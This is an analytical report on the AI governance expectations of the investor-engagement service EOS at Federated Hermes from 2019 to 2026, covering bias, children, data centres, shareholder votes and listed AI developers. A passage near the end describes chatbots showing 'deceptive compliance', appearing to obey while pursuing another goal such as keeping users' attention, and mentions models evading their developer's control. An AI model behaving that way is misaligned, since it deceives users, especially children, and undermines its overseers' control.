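| Disclosure | Be able to explain many practices, possibly in private | Publish a digital responsibility code that outsiders can verify |
| Personal data | Let users consent freely; consider an opt-out from targeted advertising | Ask users to opt in; collect as little as possible; don't use private data to monitor behaviour |
| Bias | Make reasonable efforts; no need to prove that models are unbiased | Don't use software for decisions if its neutrality can't be guaranteed |
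| Automated decisions | Make clear who is responsible | Require human approval, a right of appeal and a manual override |
| Unacceptable uses | Avoid manipulation and addiction | Also rule out autonomous weapons and tracking that infringes fundamental rights |
| Jobs and environment | Not among the six principles | Retrain staff, share productivity gains and reduce the footprint of technology |

Customers could use the public code and right of appeal that Ethos demanded, unlike explanations that investors hear in private. Ethos's position on bias is harder to defend. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof implies that a lender could usually guarantee neutrality only by choosing one definition of fairness, and Ethos didn't say which one to choose.

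The two also disagreed about what investors should worry about. Ethos warned that job losses and gig work could damage the Swiss pension system, which depends on workers' contributions. A pension fund could therefore gain from AI as a shareholder but lose from it as a pension provider. EOS's six principles do not address this conflict. Ethos based its document mainly on research by three specialists, including one at the University of Geneva, so the overlap with EOS isn't evidence that EOS influenced it.

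### The results EOS reported

By the time of the PRI case study, EOS had engaged 60 technology, banking and pharmaceutical companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It named changes at three of them: Alphabet had improved its governance of AI at the level of products and operations, Facebook had established a safety advisory board, and the Chinese insurer Ping An had published ethical principles for AI. EOS introduced the list with the phrase "subsequent to engagement by EOS", which refers only to timing, but then called the changes "successes".

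In *EOS Stewardship*, EOS at Federated Hermes counted a 30-page Google white paper on AI governance and a series of changes at YouTube among the responses to its requests. EOS's earlier private talks with Alphabet may have contributed to these, but they dated from January and February 2019, before the paper came out in April, so the paper could not have influenced them.

The Facebook example is puzzling because the company had already announced a safety advisory board in 2009, though EOS may have meant a different body. EOS did not say what it had asked Ping An for or what the company was planning before they spoke, so nobody can separate EOS's influence from the company's own plans.

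The question is hard to answer even for HSBC, where the sequence of events is clear. The bank invited EOS to speak on AI ethics in September 2019 and published its principles in February 2020. The talk may have improved the principles, but HSBC was already interested enough in the subject to invite a speaker.

EOS also reported that a European conglomerate had asked for its advice, and that the chairs of two European financial groups had answered its letters with accounts of their progress. These are signs that EOS had access to senior people, but it did not say what happened at most of the 60 companies, or how many had reached each of its four milestones.

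### Research on whether engagement works

The best evidence on EOS's methods comes from its own records. Hoepner, Oikonomou and colleagues (2023), in *ESG Shareholder Engagement and Downside Risk*, studied 1,443 engagements at 485 companies between 2005 and April 2018. They described their source only as a large British investor, but Viehs (2020), who worked for EOS's parent, identified it as Hermes EOS in *Shareholder engagement and its effects on target companies*. The researchers said the investor didn't pay for the study or have to approve it, but did cover one author's travel to present the work at conferences for its clients.

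For the main test, the researchers matched 279 of the companies with others of similar size in the same industry and, almost always, the same country. They then compared the risk of large share price falls in the two years before and after EOS first made contact. One of their measures was value at risk, here the daily loss exceeded only on the worst 5% of trading days in a month. Where companies had at least acknowledged EOS's concern, value at risk fell by 9% of its standard deviation (its typical variation across the data) relative to the matched companies. The fall was several times larger where companies had started to act. The researchers found no significant change where companies had not acknowledged the concern.

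This pattern would be expected if engagement works, but it could also arise if well-run companies are both more willing to listen to shareholders and better at reducing their risks. Hoepner and colleagues found that the two sets of companies had followed similar trends before EOS contacted them, which counts against the second explanation. They acknowledged that they could not entirely rule out a difference in later trends among the companies where engagement succeeded. EOS had also judged which engagements were successful. The difference in risk was no longer significant in the last six months of the two-year period.

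Viehs was more confident, comparing the study to a medical trial and writing that EOS's engagement was the only difference between the two groups. But EOS chose its targets, whereas a trial assigns patients at random. The researchers also reported that the targets still tended to be larger and to have lower market values relative to their book values.

Investors can learn even less about AI from the results. The fall in risk came mainly from engagements on environmental topics, especially climate change, while those on governance did not reduce risk on average. Technology companies were among the less frequent targets. The engagements that reached all four milestones took 35 months on average, about twice the time between the AI paper and EOS's list of successes. The records also stop in April 2018, the month EOS began its talks on AI.

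## How EOS revised its expectations from 2022 to 2026

In April 2022, EOS made AI part of a broader policy on digital rights, meaning human rights specific to digital products and services. EOS at Federated Hermes' *EOS Digital Rights Principles* (2022) has 13 expectations under three headings: harm to society, freedom of expression and privacy. Only one of the 13 is about AI in general, and EOS referred readers to the 2019 paper for its full AI framework.

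EOS based the policy on the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these, a company should commit to respecting human rights, check whether it is causing harm and give the people it harms access to a remedy. The six principles of 2019 did not include remedies. In 2022, EOS asked social media companies to let users appeal when moderators restrict their posts. It also wanted facial recognition suppliers to have complaint procedures for people the technology had harmed.

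### What an algorithm optimises for

EOS asked companies to disclose what they use algorithms for and to explain how the algorithms work, including "what they optimise for" and which variables they take into account. It also wanted users to decide whether algorithms should shape their experience. If a video site discloses that its recommendations maximise the time people spend watching, an investor can ask whether this goal favours extreme videos and how much revenue the site would lose by choosing a different goal.

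EOS's 2025 principles wrongly attribute this request for disclosure to the 2019 paper, which has no such wording. Chow and colleagues had said that a company should be able to explain each system's objective function, which it could do in a private meeting. EOS adopted the request in 2022 from Ranking Digital Rights, which ranks companies on their policies on expression and privacy. In the 2022 text, the request comes right after a reference to the 2019 paper, which may explain the mistake.

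EOS also became stricter about bias. In 2019 it had accepted reasonable efforts, but it now wanted companies to "eliminate" unintended racial, gender and other biases. That is harder than it sounds because reasonable tests of fairness usually conflict, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved, and EOS did not say which test mattered most.

### The response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months after EOS published the digital rights policy. EOS responded in its report on the third quarter of 2023 with *A brave new world?*, an article by Pelosi and Teverson that added three subjects to its talks with companies. EOS wanted figures on the jobs that AI displaced, clear limits on the technologies a company would use, and a better understanding of how companies lobbied on AI regulation. By then EOS had more than 60 objectives or issues related to AI, and over half of the companies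 involved were in technology or finance.

### The five areas of the 2025 principles

EOS brought these requests together in April 2025 in its *Governance Principles*, which it calls its Digital Governance Principles. The principles cover oversight, privacy and expression, harm to society, the environmental effects of data centres, and the workforce.

The requests on oversight changed most. EOS said boards should include directors with a strong understanding of new technologies and the rules on them. It also suggested a technology ethics committee chaired by a director, independent audits of AI systems, and executive pay tied to digital governance targets. It worded these three suggestions fairly softly, saying, for example, that a committee "can help" and including audits in a list of practical measures. EOS did not say how often audits should take place, what standard auditors should apply,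 or whether the company should publish their findings.

Pay targets could also backfire. A bonus for reducing the number of reported AI incidents might lead managers to report fewer, and managers could easily meet a target for staff training without making any system safer. Barnes and El Moufti (2026), reviewing that year's annual meetings for EOS, noted that American boards were reconsidering non-financial pay targets and that Apple and Coca-Cola had recently removed some.

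EOS asked companies to establish "no-go areas", uses of technology that they consider unethical or too risky. As examples, it said companies should never mislead people into thinking an AI tool is human and should require labels on deepfakes. It asked them only to consider banning the use of facial recognition to track people in public in real time, although the EU's AI Act already prohibited this in most situations. Each company otherwise decides which uses to rule out, so one with few scruples could rule out very little.

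EOS encouraged companies to report how they try to influence AI regulation and wanted these efforts to match their stated principles. An investor could then challenge a bank that publicly commits to fairness while opposing a law on bias testing. EOS also asked companies to argue for consistent rules across countries. Consistent rules can still be lax, so this is a weaker request than in 2023, when Pelosi and Teverson expected companies to support regulation that reduces harm to society.

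The privacy section mostly repeats the 2022 policy. Companies should disclose every purpose for which they collect data, and write terms that nearly all their users can find and understand. EOS encouraged them to join the Global Network Initiative, a body that sets standards for handling government demands for data or censorship, or to follow its guidance. Companies that use facial recognition should publish its accuracy, as measured by a recognised scientific body, and the sources of their image databases.

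The section on harm to society begins with children. EOS wanted companies to design AI that children might use to be safe for them, and to keep testing it for risks after release. It also asked companies to report the share of their revenue that comes from underage users, a request it first made in 2022. Investors could use that figure to see how much revenue a company would lose if governments barred children from its service. But if a 13-year-old claims to be 18 and the company doesn't notice, it will count the revenue as coming from an adult, so a low figure may mean that its age checks are poor.

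EOS added expectations for data centres, asking companies to consider energy use when they design models, choose hardware and select suppliers. One measure it recommended is power usage effectiveness, which is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A centre that runs 10 megawatts of computers and cuts its total draw from 15 megawatts to 12 improves its score from 1.5 to 1.2, but if the company then builds two more such centres, it will use 36 megawatts in all. EOS addressed this growth in total energy use only partly, through emissions targets and advice to build where the grid is well funded and runs mainly on renewable power. It also wanted operators to publish their water use, including how much of it is drinking water.

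EOS repeated its 2023 request for figures on jobs displaced and for information on wages, working conditions and retraining. It said companies should give workers enough notice or priority for other posts, and should demonstrate that AI's benefits to workers outweigh the losses. Demonstrating this may be the hardest of the new requests to meet, because a company can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave, and managers may not know how much of the reduction is due to AI.

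| Subject | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Set out in full | Listed briefly and described as still relevant | Kept |
| Board | Oversee the responsible use of AI | Have directors who understand it; consider an ethics committee | Sharpened |
| Audit | Build systems that auditors can examine | Use independent auditors | Sharpened |
| Bias | Make reasonable efforts to avoid it | Take action to eliminate it | Sharpened in 2022 |
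| Children | No separate principle | Design for child safety; report revenue from underage users | Added in 2022 |
| Jobs and no-go areas | No separate principle | Report jobs displaced; rule out some uses | Added in 2023 |
| Lobbying and data centres | No separate principle | Report lobbying, energy and water use | Added by 2025 |
| Addiction and insurance | Avoid encouraging addiction; insure where possible | No specific request | Dropped |

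EOS also left three subjects from 2022 outside the scope of the new text: unequal internet access, government internet shutdowns, and human rights in the technology supply chain.

The financial argument is stronger than in 2019, mainly because the law has changed. EOS could now point to the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. It also cited research by the consultancy Bain that found companies with a comprehensive approach to responsible AI earned twice the return on their AI investment. That doesn't show the approach raised the return, since well-managed companies may be better at both.

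### Talks with banks and technology companies

EOS applied its governance requests to Canadian banks. According to Pensions for Purpose's *Engagement case study*, EOS pressed the Bank of Montreal for comprehensive governance of the ethical use of AI. They also discussed assessing how much impact the bank's automated decision systems had.

EOS has described its talks with the Royal Bank of Canada in more detail. In 2020 it asked the bank to publish ethical principles for AI and encouraged it to make one director responsible for AI. The bank replied in 2021 that its board discussed AI but had no designated expert. After a shareholder proposal in 2023, the bank said that the board received regular reports on AI projects and that the risk committee reviewed the risks. Pelosi and Teverson concluded that this, with the directors' expertise, was enough. EOS had therefore accepted less than it first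 suggested, and the shareholder proposal may have done as much as EOS to get the bank to disclose this information.

EOS has also used the 2025 principles in Asia. EOS at Federated Hermes' *Public Engagement Report Q1 2026* (2026) describes a meeting with an independent director of a large Chinese technology company, which it does not name. EOS advised on no-go areas, and the director acknowledged concerns about jobs lost to AI.

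EOS's largest recent effort concerns children. *Mitigating AI risks to children* (Teverson and Pandit, 2026) describes meetings with Apple, Meta, Baidu, Kuaishou, Weibo and LY Corp, which runs Yahoo Japan's service for children. EOS worked on these meetings with Nomisha Kurian of the University of Warwick, who studies the "empathy gap", the failure of language models to account for a child's real situation. For example, a chatbot might answer a dangerous question fluently without detecting that a child had asked it.

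Apple relied heavily on technical filters, such as on-device nudity detection, while Chinese platforms tended to move children into a separate "minor mode". Weibo's version limits children to approved accounts and content. Teverson and Pandit said EOS would consider whether practices in one market should inform what it expects elsewhere. A minor mode is easier for investors to check than a filter, but it depends on strict age verification, which can require platforms to collect more personal data from all users.

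The article covers Meta only briefly. EOS had been pressing the company since 2022 to reduce the harm social media does to children and other vulnerable people. In 2025 it had what it called a "constructive discussion" with Meta's lawyers about new parental controls, and it encouraged more transparency. EOS did not claim to have brought about the controls. It took a tougher line in its voting, and in the first half of 2026 it applied its clients' human rights voting policy at Meta. That policy indicates votes against directors where a company has contributed to severe harm and failed to provide a remedy. Barnes and El Moufti listed Meta among 15 such companies without giving the reason in each case, so the votes may not have concerned children or AI.

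EOS at Federated Hermes lists AI as one of three "rapidly evolving topics", alongside geopolitics and the climate transition. AI is not one of its four priority themes for 2026, which are board effectiveness, the energy transition, human and labour rights, and human capital. But it comes up within those themes, through unfair bias, retraining and the emissions of industries that supply AI companies. This arrangement makes sense for a subject that affects so many industries, though it is hard to tell from it how much time EOS spends on AI.

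### Votes on AI proposals

EOS has used the 2025 principles to judge shareholder proposals on AI. Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes (2025) report its positions for 2025 in *Proposals fall as shareholders adjust to market sea-change*, and Barnes and El Moufti report those for 2026.

| Season | Company | What the proposal asked for | EOS's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Many Canadian companies | A commitment to the government's voluntary code on advanced generative AI | Did not support |
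| 2025 | Alphabet and Meta | A report on child safety | For |
| 2026 | Largest Canadian banks | Reports on "human first" AI in senior decisions, risk assessment and lending | For |
| 2026 | Meta | Better information on the risks of using outside data to train AI | For |
| 2026 | Walmart | A report on its principles for handling AI's effects on workers | For |
| 2026 | IBM | A report on its methods for eliminating bias from AI models | Against |
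| 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Reports on meeting environmental goals as AI's energy demand grows | For |

EOS mostly supported requests for reports and opposed a request to adopt a Canadian code. It generally liked the code, but thought each board should first study whether it suited the company. EOS explained its opposition in Canada in 2025 and its support there in 2026 with almost the same sentence, about letting companies choose the practices most relevant to them. The two positions are compatible, since a report leaves a bank free to choose its own policy.

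The IBM decision is harder to assess. EOS asks companies to eliminate bias, yet it opposed a proposal for a report on how IBM does so. It based the decision on a review of IBM's practices and on "insights gained from our past dialogues". EOS may well have learned enough in those talks to think the report unnecessary, but other shareholders did not take part in them and would have had only the report. EOS also treated the Canadian banks' progress on disclosure as a reason to support the proposals at those banks, though such progress could equally have been a reason to oppose them.

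In 2025 EOS wrote that it "recommended" votes, but the 2026 review says that its clients' policies "indicated" them. The new wording makes the clients responsible for each decision, although, as with IBM, EOS still had to decide how a general policy applied to a particular proposal.

EOS did not report how much support the proposals in the table received, but votes at Apple's meeting in early 2025 give some idea of what other shareholders thought. A proposal on the ethical use of data for AI received 11% support, and another on privacy and child protection received 9%, according to Boardroom Alpha, which tracks shareholder votes. Both received less support than a 2020 proposal for a human rights committee at Alphabet, which received 16.3%. EOS's clients also had fewer shareholder proposals to vote on in the United States. They voted on 404 in the first half of 2026, compared with 473 a year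 earlier, as regulatory changes led to more exclusions, withdrawals and private settlements.

EOS examines a company's board even if the company hasn't received a proposal. It reads committee charters and looks at directors' experience to judge whether the board is competent to oversee AI.

### Advanced AI

The 2025 principles mention artificial general intelligence once. EOS at Federated Hermes defined it as AI that surpasses human abilities across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and cited it and quantum computing as reasons to build good governance early. EOS did not ask developers to test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. It also did not ask them to say in advance what test result would make them delay a release.

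Some of the general requests could still cover these dangers. Directors who understand the technology could order tests for dangerous capabilities, and an independent auditor could check the tests. A company could also include these capabilities in its no-go areas. EOS told companies to plan how they would respond to unlikely cyberattacks with extreme consequences, and it recommended the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Most companies that EOS talks with buy or adapt AI rather than build the most advanced models, so detailed requests about dangerous capabilities would be irrelevant to them.

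That defence doesn't work as well for the few companies that do build such models. An audit covers only what the auditor is hired to examine, so a company could pass one on privacy and bias without testing whether its model can plan a cyberattack. No-go areas are similarly limited because they mostly concern how people use a system. A developer may discover a dangerous ability during training, before anyone has decided how to use the model, and anyone who steals the model will ignore the list of forbidden uses. EOS could close much of this gap with a short supplement for advanced developers, like the separate appendix for technology companies that Chow and colleagues wrote in 2019.

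EOS came somewhat closer to the subject in 2026. Teverson and Pandit warned that advanced chatbots might show "deceptive compliance", appearing to follow their instructions while pursuing another goal, in this case keeping the user's attention. They described training models on explicit values as one response. But they raised deceptive compliance as a risk to children and did not request tests for it.

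### Which AI developers shareholders can reach

Shareholders can vote only at companies whose shares they hold, which for most investors means listed companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the US and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in China were listed long before EOS wrote its 2025 principles. Two more AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic later raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported, so its new shareholders missed the 2026 voting season.

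OpenAI has so far only filed preliminary paperwork for an IPO, which it did confidentially on 8 June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The company said it had not made a final decision on timing, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, EOS can write to its board but cannot back the letter with clients' votes at a public annual meeting.

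Even at a listed developer, outside shareholders may be unable to win a vote. At Alphabet in 2020, for example, the founders held a majority of the votes.
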